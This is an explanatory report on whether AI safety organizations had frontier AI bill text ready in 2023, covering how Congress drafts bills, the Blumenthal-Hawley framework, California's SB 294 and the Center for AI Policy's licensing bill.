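# Whether AI safety groups had frontier AI bills drafted when lawmakers were receptive in 2023

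## The 2023 opening and how outside groups supply bill text

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, members of the US Congress began asking outsiders how to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The outsiders they could ask included AI safety organizations, such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. These groups had many recommendations, but they did not necessarily have bills. A recommendation can be as brief as "license the largest models", but a bill also has to define those models, name the official who grants the license and set the penalty for operating without one.

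Most of the argument in 2023 was about three legal instruments. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a covered model. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm. Ordinary negligence rules require the injured person to show that the developer was careless, while strict liability removes that requirement.

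### March to October 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of "large pools of computational capability" and liability for harm that AI causes, but gave each proposal only a few words. The institute followed with a paper of policy recommendations on 12 April.

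In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in the Senate. In his written testimony, he called regulation "essential" and suggested safety requirements that might include a government licensing or registration system, according to the Los Angeles Times' July article *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*. Altman had by then met at least 100 lawmakers. Also in May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Altman and others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

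Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced his plan in June. It set out five broad principles and an unusual procedure in which senators would hear from company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups at closed-door "AI Insight Forums" before anyone wrote a comprehensive bill. The first forum met on 13 September. Schumer said everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI. Senator Josh Hawley, who had released an outline of a licensing law with Senator Richard Blumenthal that month, complained that "nothing is advancing". On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set reporting requirements for models trained with more than a specified amount of computation.

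*U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Covington dated 20 October, counted nearly three dozen congressional hearings on AI so far that year and more than 30 AI-focused bills in the Congress that had opened in January. Those are large numbers for a subject that was new to most members. But the hearings ranged over patents, elections, border security and competition with China, and several of the bills that had cleared a committee dealt with the federal government's own use of AI. The counts therefore don't show how much of the interest was in catastrophic risk. The figures also stop in October 2023, so they show that attention was high that year but not that it peaked then.

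OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that 123 companies, universities and trade associations lobbied on issues including AI in the first quarter of 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. Together they spent $94 million, but that total may include lobbying on other issues, so it doesn't show how much they spent on AI.

By the summer, Congress had produced little of substance itself. The same reporter found that most proposals would set up commissions or pay for studies. The best-known House bill, from Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo, would have created a commission of 20 experts, with an interim report due six months after their appointment and a final report six months after that. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told the paper, "I don't think we're in a position to know what to do."

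Staff at the Center for AI Safety noticed the same gap. *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, a September issue of the center's newsletter, said that discussions of AI policy were often conceptual and lacked concrete legislative proposals, whereas there were many bills on social media and other digital platforms. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had a bill to create a federal agency for platforms, and Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had one to require platforms to get a federal license. The newsletter was describing the debate as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the center had unpublished draft bills of its own.

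### Where a bill's words come from

Anyone may write a federal bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023). Outside groups can therefore draft bill text for members to introduce.

Members of Congress rarely write bill text themselves. In *The Origins of Legislation* (2015), Sitaraman, a law professor who drew partly on his experience as senior counsel to Senator Warren, describes them as decision-makers who set a direction and leave the wording to staff. Each member has a handful of legislative assistants, and in the House, where offices are smaller, one assistant may cover many unrelated subjects. Committee staff work for the chair or the senior member of the minority party, not for the committee as a whole. An AI group looking for someone to read its bill text in 2023 would therefore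 have been dealing with a busy generalist in a member's office or a specialist loyal to one committee leader.

That staffer can write a first draft or start from someone else's. Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 congressional drafters for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*. By Sitaraman's summary, staff attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts and another 25% to the White House and federal agencies. These figures are staff impressions that nobody checked against files, but if they are roughly right, bills are commonly first drafted outside Congress.

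A member who receives a proposal from outside may introduce it as submitted or have it redrafted, according to the Library of Congress' *Sources of Legislation*. House rules let sponsors print "by request" after their names to distance themselves from the proposal. Sitaraman notes that private authorship is frequent but that public examples are few, because members do not like to admit that an interest group wrote their bill. He points to press reports that Citigroup wrote a 2013 bill on the regulation of swaps, a kind of financial contract. An AI safety group could therefore have given lawmakers bill text in 2023 that never appeared under its name, and a search of public documents would miss it.

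Members then go to their chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan lawyers turn their instructions into bill text. No House rule requires this, but the Congressional Research Service describes it as nearly universal. The lawyers can write a whole bill from a short statement of policy goals, but more typically a staffer writes a first draft and the lawyers correct it, according to staff interviews that Sitaraman cites. The work is slower than it sounds because a new measure has to fit existing law. The Senate office's guide, *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*, stresses that a drafter must relate each proposal to earlier enactments to avoid unintended consequences.

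An outside group cannot ask the House Office of the Legislative Counsel to draft a bill. The office works in confidence for members and committees, and directs members of the public to their own representative. It had about 50 attorneys in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*. By statute, they serve conference negotiators first, then committees, then members managing a bill on the floor, and individual members last. The attorneys also advise on drafts that other people have prepared. One practical reason for an individual member to bring a decent draft is that it takes less of the attorneys' time than starting from an idea.

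To introduce a bill in the House, a sponsor only has to sign it and drop it into the "hopper", a box on the House floor, or have it emailed to the clerk. The bill gets a number, and the Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. From then on, the sponsor can change the text only by amendment. Committee members may hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the floor, but they ignore most bills. To become law, the bill must then pass both chambers in identical form and go to the President. House members introduced an average of about 20 bills and resolutions each per Congress between 1973 and 2020, so a bill's introduction is weak evidence that anybody with power wants it.

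Two cases in Sitaraman's article suggest that when powerful people want a law, even a very long bill can be drafted within months. In March 2009, the chairs of three House committees agreed to write a health care bill jointly, and by early June they had a first draft of what became the Affordable Care Act. In February 2009, President Obama and Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, had decided that the executive branch would write the first version of financial reform. Over the following months, White House and Treasury staff wrote a white paper and then a draft bill, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In both cases the decision to legislate came before the text, which counts against the idea that Congress can only act on bills written beforehand. But in both cases the president and committee chairs agreed, and they could call on agencies full of experts.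 In October 2023, by Covington's account, Congress had reached no consensus on either the substance of an AI law or the procedure for writing one.

### Why a finished draft might help

The usual argument for having text ready comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes lawmaking as three separate streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should fix. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often with no particular problem in view. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and who holds which office. Occasionally the three meet, and a law can pass. Kingdon calls this period a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting.

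Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that a solution may have to exist before a problem gets policymakers' attention, because that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has time to think through options from scratch. This order differs from the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and then choose one. They add that many windows for major change open, but most close unused. An advocacy guide from the Commons Library advises campaigners to have their pet proposal ready before the window opens. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists careful thought, technical viability and ease of implementation as features of a strong proposal.

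None of these writers quite says that the proposal must be in statutory language. A well-developed policy idea that a committee's lawyers could turn into text in a few weeks might satisfy Kingdon's theory just as well, so the theory does not show that advocates need a bill ready. Cairney (2017) likes the framework but complains that most scholars apply it superficially, since its concepts are flexible enough to fit almost any case. In hindsight, it is easy to find a window for a law that passed or a missing solution for one that failed. The window metaphor cannot establish whether 2023 was a real opportunity for frontier AI legislation, with political will as well as attention.

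A theory of lobbying helps explain what a draft bill does for the lawmaker who receives it. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) addresses the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This makes sense if the purpose of lobbying is to help allies who are short of time, rather than to buy votes or change minds.

Hall and Deardorff's model uses introductory economics. A legislator has a fixed amount of effort, made up of her own and her staff's time and knowledge, to divide between issue A and everything else. On a graph with progress on A along one axis and progress on all other issues along the other, a downward-sloping budget line shows the combinations her office can achieve. She picks the point on the line that best fits her priorities. In earlier theories, lobbyists tried to influence those priorities. In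 this model, the priorities stay the same and the lobbyist moves the budget line by supplying policy expertise, intelligence about what other legislators will do, and labor.

If a lobbyist hands a legislator material for a speech she already planned to give, her budget line shifts outward in parallel, and she may well spend most of the saved hours on something else. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a simple grant. They think lobbying more often resembles a matching grant, where the help is worth more as the office puts in more effort of its own. In their example, a lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, and the legislator likes it and tells an assistant to drop what he is doing and work out the details. Issue A gains more than it would have from a simple grant, and the office may spend less time on some low-priority issue. A model bill, which is statutory text that outsiders write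 for lawmakers to adopt or adapt, seems closer to a matching grant, because it has no effect until an office assigns someone to negotiate it, take it to the legislative counsel and find cosponsors.

The model predicts that groups with no campaign money and no mass membership should still get meetings, because they bring research and labor, and citizen groups are good at producing credible research. But subsidies cost money to produce. Hall and Deardorff concede that richer interests can afford more of them, and business dominates federal lobbying. The model also predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach opponents or the undecided, except shortly before a close public vote on which some legislators have only weak preferences. Congress never got near such a vote on frontier AI in 2023. Help should be most effective when it goes to allies who can get things done, such as the leaders of the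 relevant committee. Hall and Deardorff built the theory to fit patterns that other scholars had already observed and offered its further predictions for testing, so it is better treated as a reasoned expectation than as a finding. If the theory is right, a group that sent a model bill to every office on Capitol Hill in 2023 would have seen only a few pick it up, namely those that already wanted such a law and had the staff time to work on it.

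## What counts as having a bill ready

Whether AI safety organizations had bills ready in 2023 depends on how finished a proposal has to be. By mid-September, there were lists of policy ideas online for regulating frontier AI, a framework from two U.S. senators for a licensing law, and a numbered bill in the California legislature. None of these would have required developers to do anything, even if a legislature had passed it word for word.

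### Degrees of completeness

Proposals differ in how much of the work of drafting a bill is already done. The four-level scale below was devised for this report to compare them, and its examples are made-up licensing rules.

- An idea names an instrument and goes no further: developers of the most capable models should need a license.
- A framework lists what the law should do, without the wording that would do it: an independent body should issue the licenses, and applicants should first test their models for dangerous abilities.
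- A specified design settles the agency, scope, budget and procedure: the Department of Commerce should license every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, on a budget of $20 million a year, and decide each application within 90 days.
- Statutory text is wording that a legislature could enact as it stands. One clause defines a covered model, another forbids anyone to train one without a license, and others give the department its powers and set the fine.

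Turning a framework into a design mostly means making political choices, any of which can lose supporters. Writing the bill's text from that design is mostly legal work, which Congress employs lawyers to do. The two steps overlap, because writing a clause often exposes a choice that nobody noticed in the design. For example, the drafter of a rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP has to decide whether fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, counts toward the total.

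A bill's length is a poor guide to whether it is complete. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, has argued that a very helpful bill can be only three pages long.

A finished bill can still be useless to lawmakers if they can't see it, so availability is separate from completeness. A draft shared with only one congressional staffer is available to one office out of more than 500. Testing by outsiders is separate too. Company lawyers, engineers and opponents can find loopholes in a bill, but they need its wording to do this properly. Sponsorship depends on members of Congress, who may ignore an excellent draft or sponsor a bad one.

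To judge whether lawmakers could have used a group's work in 2023, it is sensible to ask whether the group had statutory text that at least some offices could obtain. A bill with no sponsor and an embarrassing loophole would still count, though both problems would hurt its chances.

### Ideas and frameworks

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on 17 April 2023, a month before Altman's Senate testimony. He was giving his own opinions, not either organization's. He wanted the government to require licenses for developing frontier models and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips. He also wanted export controls on models above some level of capability or training computation, and clearer liability for developers whose systems cause concrete harm. His list also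 included independent safety evaluations, incident reporting and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

Most of the entries are a few sentences long. In the one on licensing frontier models, Muehlhauser explains that licenses would help the government see who is developing potentially dangerous models and control their spread, but he names no agency and gives no conditions for granting a license. A few entries contain something a drafter could use. For chips, he suggests the capability threshold from the October 2022 export controls, a definition already in force. For models, he suggests a threshold of as much computation as $1 billion could buy at the time. That would be awkward in a statute because the amount depends on the price of computing on a particular day, so a drafter would probably want to convert it into FLOP.

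Muehlhauser wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the ideas in his post in enough detail to implement immediately. He thought that none had received enough scrutiny, that many could do more harm than good, and that the post wasn't detailed enough for readers to know exactly what to advocate. He invited people with useful skills or money to fill in a form if they wanted to develop the ideas further.

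His judgment deserves some weight, since people were coming to him for such ideas and he knew of experts working on them, but it covers only what he knew in April. He also wrote that experts had "begun to draft the potential details" for most of the ideas. He didn't include those details, which could have been anything from bullet points to clauses of a bill.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a more complete framework on 7 September, according to *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Blumenthal chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior minority member. They were allies with the power to act, which made them close to the ideal recipients for a model bill in Hall and Deardorff's theory.

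The document from Senator Blumenthal's office has five headings and about 500 words, and nearly every sentence is about what somebody "should" do. It settles some contested points. The licensing body would be independent, and people harmed by AI could themselves sue the companies. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI. Licensed developers would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. A drafter would still have had to ask the senators many more questions.

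| Heading | What the senators proposed | What a drafter would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models, or of models for high-risk uses, register with an independent body that can audit applicants | How to define both groups, for which GPT-4 and facial recognition are the only examples; whether to create a new agency; whether the license comes before training or before release; when the body may refuse or revoke it; the penalty for operating without one; the budget |
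| Legal accountability | The oversight body and injured people can take companies to court | Whether the injured person must prove carelessness; which harms count; whether the developer, the business using the model or both must pay; how to amend Section 230 |
| National security | Export controls and sanctions limit transfers of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries | Which models and chips; which other countries; which department decides; how the new limits fit the existing ones |
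| Transparency | Developers disclose essential information about data, accuracy and safety; providers watermark deepfakes or disclose them in some other technical way | How much information is essential; what companies may withhold as trade secrets; which researchers get access to data; what makes a watermark good enough |
| Consumers and children | Companies tell people when AI makes important decisions about them and offer human review; "strict limits" apply to generative AI involving children | Which decisions are important enough; who conducts the review and how fast; what the limits are and up to what age |

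The framework's most serious gaps are in its treatment of licensing. It moves from registration in one sentence to licensing in the next, although the two can be very different. A company that registers tells the government what it is doing, whereas a company that applies for a license can be refused. The senators committed only to "considering" enforcement by state attorneys general. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, responded that licensing would first require definitions of the safety, responsibility and harm at issue. It also cited news reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill. For an outside group with a licensing bill ready that September, the senators would have been obvious people to approach.

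### Bills that impose no duties

A proposal can also have a bill number and still be incomplete. On 13 September 2023, California state senator Scott Wiener announced SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, calls it an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to enact later and imposes no duties. SB 294 was not eligible to go through the normal process at that stage of the year.

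The plan behind the bill was fairly detailed. Developers of frontier models would disclose which dangers they were testing for and what they would do if warning signs appeared. A reviewing body would assess these disclosures and carry out audits. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. Developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would be liable.

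But the bill itself was less than three pages long, according to TIME, and specified no compute threshold. It also didn't define "frontier" models, as the law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023). Wiener told TIME that legislators would later choose the threshold and decide whether companies or individual employees should be liable. He didn't think any existing agency could implement the law right away, and Government Technology's *AI Bill Could Create State Agency to Regulate the Tech* reported that the job might go to a new agency or an existing one. SB 294 was therefore a framework on the four-level scale, much like the Blumenthal-Hawley document.

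Wiener introduced so little because he wanted feedback first. He said that putting legislative text "in print" was the best way to get it, and he planned to collect comments through the autumn and have a full policy ready in January. His office had already consulted experts, including the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization founded by Paul Christiano. So at least one such organization was advising a legislator on a frontier AI bill by September 2023. It is unclear whether it supplied any of the wording, since "consulted" could mean anything from a phone call to a marked-up draft.

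SB 294 also shows why a bill's official history can be a poor guide to when its text was written. *California Senate Bill SB294* (2023), a page on the legislation tracker LegiPlex, dates the bill's introduction to 2 February 2023, seven months before Wiener's announcement. He probably added the AI language later by amending an existing bill, in which case the February date doesn't show when that language was written. The detailed rules came in a separate bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's page on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

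Some intent bills contain even less. The entire operative text of AB 3095, a California Assembly bill from February 2024, is one sentence declaring an intent "to enact legislation relating to artificial intelligence", according to CalMatters' page *AB 3095* (2024). The bill failed. But a bare statement of intent can also be a placeholder for a serious law. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with an intent clause about safeguards for frontier models, which LegiPlex's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reproduces. Governor Gavin Newsom later signed SB 53 into law as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, according to CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance*. Somebody wrote the actual rules in between, and the date of that work is a better measure of readiness than the date the bill was introduced.

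### Whether a specified design is enough

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* is the hardest document to classify. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote the memo, and the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy organization, published it. They proposed that Congress require developers to report dangerous abilities in their models to a single government office. The office would sort the reports and send them to working groups, each under an agency with the relevant expertise, to prepare defenses.

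In the memo's example, a company discovers during development that its model can find and exploit software flaws without help. It tells the office, which forwards the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency confirms that the model works on some older systems, then arranges for the developer and the operators of critical infrastructure to use the model to look for flaws and patch them.

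Much of the design is specific. The office would belong to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It would start with $8 million a year, enough to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. Developers would have to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A report would include the developer's test results, its plans for reducing the danger, and the amount and location of the computing power it used. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which competitors might want to steal.

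Green-Lowe thought this was good enough because, in his view, a legislator who found the memo convincing could hand it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel and get a bill back. He had no obvious motive to judge it generously, since his own organization had written model legislation and he was urging researchers to do the same.

As a general test, however, his is too easy to pass. The office can work from a short statement of policy goals, so the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would pass too. A better measure is how many policy questions the lawyers would have to send back to the member. For the framework there would be at least twenty. For the memo there would be far fewer, although some of them matter a great deal:

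- What happens to a company that fails to report? The memo sets no penalty, and a mandatory rule without one is close to a polite request.
- Who may change the threshold? The memo proposes that the law allow for updates, perhaps down to 10²⁵ FLOP or up to 10²⁷, but doesn't give anyone the power to make them.
- What exactly goes in a report? The memo lists the contents but leaves the format and level of detail to a later process.
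- Do existing laws do enough to keep the reports confidential and protect whistleblowers? If not, Congress would have to write new protections, for which the memo suggests the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a partial model.

A sponsor with firm views could probably answer these questions in a few meetings, so Green-Lowe seems mostly right about this memo. His conclusion may not apply to licensing, though. According to the memo, its plan puts no restrictions on how companies conduct their activities. A licensing law has to restrict those activities, so it needs grounds for refusing and revoking licenses and a way for companies to appeal, and opponents will fight over each of these.

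In any case, the memo came too late for lawmakers in 2023. It discusses Executive Order 14110, so it can't have been written before the end of October 2023. It is based on a longer report, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, which is dated June 2024.

### Drafts that nobody published

Public documents can prove that a text existed by a certain date, but not that none existed. Muehlhauser's remark about experts drafting details is good evidence that unpublished work was under way by April 2023. *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, a catalogue last updated on 10 July 2023, credits "a private list" for some of its sources, and many ideas for reducing AI risk circulated in private Google Docs. These unpublished documents may have contained only vague ideas and no statutory text, but people in this field often kept their policy work private.

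Secrecy around drafting in Congress makes the gap worse. US tax law also limits charities' spending on lobbying, which may have made some groups reluctant to publicize a draft, though that is a guess.

Finding no draft bill doesn't prove that none existed. A failed search is weak evidence about whether some group had a draft on a private drive in June 2023, but much better evidence about whether lawmakers in general could have picked up a bill, because a staffer with no contacts among AI safety groups would have had to rely on much the same public sources. A draft that a group gave quietly to one senator would have been ready only for that senator. If the senator had introduced it, the text would now be public under the senator's name.

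Interviews with people involved at the time could fill some of the gap. But people use "proposal", "framework" and "draft legislation" loosely, and someone who remembers having a bill in 2023 may be remembering a two-page list of recommendations. A dated copy of the draft would show that a bill existed. Without one, the best evidence would be a description, from someone who read the draft, of how it defined a covered model and what penalty it set.

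## Licensing: from recommendations to a drafted statute

The Center for AI Policy probably came closest among AI safety organizations to having a licensing bill in 2023. It had some draft text by late August but didn't post a complete bill until March 2024. Other groups that took up licensing after Altman suggested it to the Senate in May 2023 wrote recommendations, which Congress would have had to draft into legislation itself.

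### Recommendations in 2023

In June, the Center for AI Safety responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked for public comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. The agency advises the president and can't license AI developers. The response could influence the executive branch's thinking, but it wasn't a bill that a member of Congress could introduce.

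In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation* why the most capable models might need their own rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a released model, and it is hard to keep its abilities from spreading. The first matters most for licensing, because if nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, a regulator who first hears of it on release day may be too late.

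The paper recommended safety standards, a duty on companies to register and report their work, and some way to make them comply. Licensing was one option for ensuring compliance, and giving a supervisory authority the power to enforce the standards was another. The paper also suggested some first standards: developers should assess a model's risks before releasing it, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

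A drafter could have turned those standards into license conditions fairly easily. But the paper did not choose between licensing and the alternatives, so it was a framework rather than a specified design. It was also revised until at least 7 November 2023, so the latest version's wording may differ from what lawmakers could read in July.

The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, also made recommendations in a joint paper. They published it after Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework in September, so the senators can't have worked from the published version.

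### The Center for AI Policy's draft

The Center for AI Policy introduced itself online in late August 2023 with a post that also advertised jobs. The post described "our proposed legislation", which would create a federal authority to monitor hardware and license frontier AI development, and make developers strictly liable for severe harms. The center also asked for donations, partly to pay researchers and lawyers to "optimize our legislative text".

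The center was trying to do what Kingdon's theory recommends. It said that many AI governance groups were doing research and building credibility for later, whereas it wanted to get a law passed "during this policy window". But it was very small. Its post listed four staff members, including one lawyer, Jason Green-Lowe. It was still looking for someone to run its government affairs, with applications open until 30 October. It also described itself as short of money, and said that about $150,000 would pay for one more full-time employee. The center was having trouble paying for bill drafting, which is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to give their allies.

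The best evidence of how much text the Center for AI Policy had drafted comes from the comments under its post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common subject. Readers argued about a numerical definition of frontier AI, and several thought it would cover far more models than the center claimed. The center replied that it had chosen the numbers because "we need a concrete legal definition for frontier AI". A group with only a list of ideas doesn't usually have to defend a cutoff, so at least the definition was probably close to statutory form.

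The rest was still open to change. When asked whether developers had checked its claim that the rules would not affect most of them, the center said it was talking to academics, AI ethics researchers, small companies and civil society groups. It said that if they disagreed, it would either rethink the proposals or stop making the claim. One reader pointed out that people in the same thread already disagreed.

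Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, the center's operations director, also gave an interview. According to the introduction to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, they had met more than 50 congressional staffers and were "in the process of drafting a model bill". They must have given the interview before 11 March 2024, when the bill was already online, and probably after the August launch.

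This seems to contradict the launch post, since an organization with "legislative text" has already drafted something. The most likely explanation is that the center had a rough or partial draft in August and spent the following months rewriting it. Alternatively, the term "proposed legislation" may have overstated what was a detailed plan with a few finished definitions.

There is no good evidence that any congressional office received the text in 2023. The center didn't claim to have shared a draft, either in its launch post or in the introduction to the interview. It had plenty of chances to share one during its fifty meetings, and a staffer may well have seen a page or two. The earlier meetings, in May and June 2023, took place before the center had announced itself.

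The complete bill appeared on the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) page, dated 11 March 2024, more than six months after the launch. The center invited congressional offices to use all or part of it and offered to help adapt it. It formally announced the bill on 9 April in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with a one-page summary and an explainer for each section. These would have been useful to the overworked generalists who read bills in most members' offices.

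On the March page, the Center for AI Policy described its bill as corresponding to "Line of Effort 4" of a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, though it didn't agree with every suggestion in the plan. Gladstone, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department, wrote the plan after contacting more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. Its recommendations were close enough to the bill's permits, hardware monitoring, liability rules, new federal office and emergency powers for the center to present the two together. That doesn't settle whether Gladstone had written any statutory text. This is a guess, but the center would have had less reason to offer its own bill as the counterpart if the plan had come with one. Either way, a report from early 2024 could not have helped the lawmakers who were asking for advice in 2023.

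### Who would have needed a permit

The most detailed public account of the bill's contents is *RTFB* (2024) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI and broadly favors regulating it. He went through the bill section by section and quoted the most disputed clauses, but skipped parts he took to be boilerplate.

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a head whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To attract experts, the agency could pay 150% of the usual government salary for many posts. But the conflict rules would have excluded many of the people who knew most about frontier models, and Mowshowitz worried that these rules were too harsh.

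The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers, initially based partly on the amount of computation used to train them. It imposed no duties on developers of low-concern systems. Before training a medium-concern system, a developer had to register a plan that gave the developer's identity, the maximum computation, the location, the system's purpose and its final scores on certain benchmarks (standard tests). Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for test scores before training. The developer then had to test the system every month. If it scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, it became high-concern, and the developer had to stop training and report it.

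High-concern systems were those with at least one ability that could pose a major security risk, plus any system at or very near the frontier of AI development. The second criterion covered leading models even if nobody had found anything dangerous in them, which addressed the concern in Anderljung and colleagues' paper about abilities that appear unexpectedly. The leading companies would therefore always have needed permits, even if their latest models turned out to be harmless.

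A company that wanted to train a frontier chatbot in its own data center and sell access to it would need four permits, each with its own conditions.

| Permit | What it covers | When the company must apply again | What the agency considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | It substantially changes or adds to the chips | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
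| Training | One particular system | It wants features that it left out of the first application | Why the intended abilities are safe, a theory predicting how they will develop, a plan to halt if the theory is wrong, protection against the model escaping |
| Model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned | Possession of one set of weights | It wants to hold a different set | Customers' identities, protection against theft, access only for permit holders, how dangerous the weights are |
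| Deployment | One final version for a specified set of users | It substantially changes the model or the users | Evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", tracing of its use, plans to monitor it and shut it down, risks such as bioweapons, hacking and self-replication |

The second column explains much of the likely burden. A company that improves its products every few weeks could spend a lot of time applying for permits. Mowshowitz accepted the reasons for having four permits but doubted that the government would approve trivial changes quickly and save its attention for new risks. He also couldn't tell what counted as a new "feature". He got one reading from Google's Gemini model, under which a company might need another training permit to add a button that clears the chat history.

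The bill included some relief for developers. It grandfathered existing systems and offered a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialized products, such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz was uneasy about including image generators because they can do real harm. He would have preferred to base the fast track on what a system can do rather than what its developer plans to sell it for. The bill waived application fees for research and open-source projects but didn't set the amount for anyone else.

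### Who would have decided, and by what standard

The agency's head would have appointed human officials called "AI judges". For each application, the agency would draw a panel of three judges at random, and private technical evaluators would help them. The panel would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The draft allowed for the possibility that the agency would have too few staff to meet this deadline, but this did not reassure Mowshowitz.

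A company that lost could appeal to a board with fixed membership, which could consider the case afresh, and then go to court. Mowshowitz objected that criminal courts give defendants several chances because their worst mistake is to convict an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake in licensing would be to approve a dangerous model. He suggested making the requirements easier but giving companies fewer chances to meet them. The comparison is a little unfair to the drafters, because US agencies normally have to answer to the courts, and a licensing law that denied companies an appeal would be much easier to attack.

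Judges were to decide applications by points, using rubrics that the agency would write for the considerations in the table and update as needed. The agency would also score an applicant's plans for insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its record of forecasting what its models could do, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. It could make approval conditional on outside audits, limits on computation, watermarks or insurance.

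The bill did not set the standard a model had to meet to get a permit, so a company reading it in 2024 could not have worked out whether its next model would get one. The center deliberately left that standard to a new agency. Congress often does this, and the result is still statutory text. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had a different kind of gap, because it left the basic choices to whoever would draft the law. The center had made most of those choices. Its bill would create the agency and require companies to get permission both before training and before release, and people who ignored a refusal could face prison.

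The points system worried Mowshowitz more than almost anything else in the bill, because a company could follow every rule and still be refused a permit over its reputation. An administration could use that discretion against a newcomer or somebody it disliked, such as Elon Musk. But he thought fixed rules would have to be much stricter to achieve the same safety, since a company determined to evade them would find gaps. He wanted more hard requirements and fewer points, with some judgment left to officials.

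The bill placed "extremely high-concern" systems in a tier above the high-concern one. The agency would have had 12 months to define them and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying them. It was to consider, for example, whether a system's architecture was fundamentally safe, whether there was a mathematical proof of its alignment, and whether it was inherently unable to copy itself without human help or to assist with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz didn't think any system that belonged in this tier could meet such requirements with the methods of the time. In practice, then, the bill would have banned the most dangerous systems until somebody invented better methods, but Congress would have had to vote on it without knowing which systems the ban would cover.

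### Hardware, penalties and emergency powers

Besides requiring hardware permits, the bill would have had the agency track high-performance AI hardware, so that it could notice when someone had assembled enough to train a frontier model. In his account of this section, Mowshowitz asked what counted as high-performance. A vague definition would make it hard for chip sellers to know which sales to report and for Congress to estimate how many people the agency would need.

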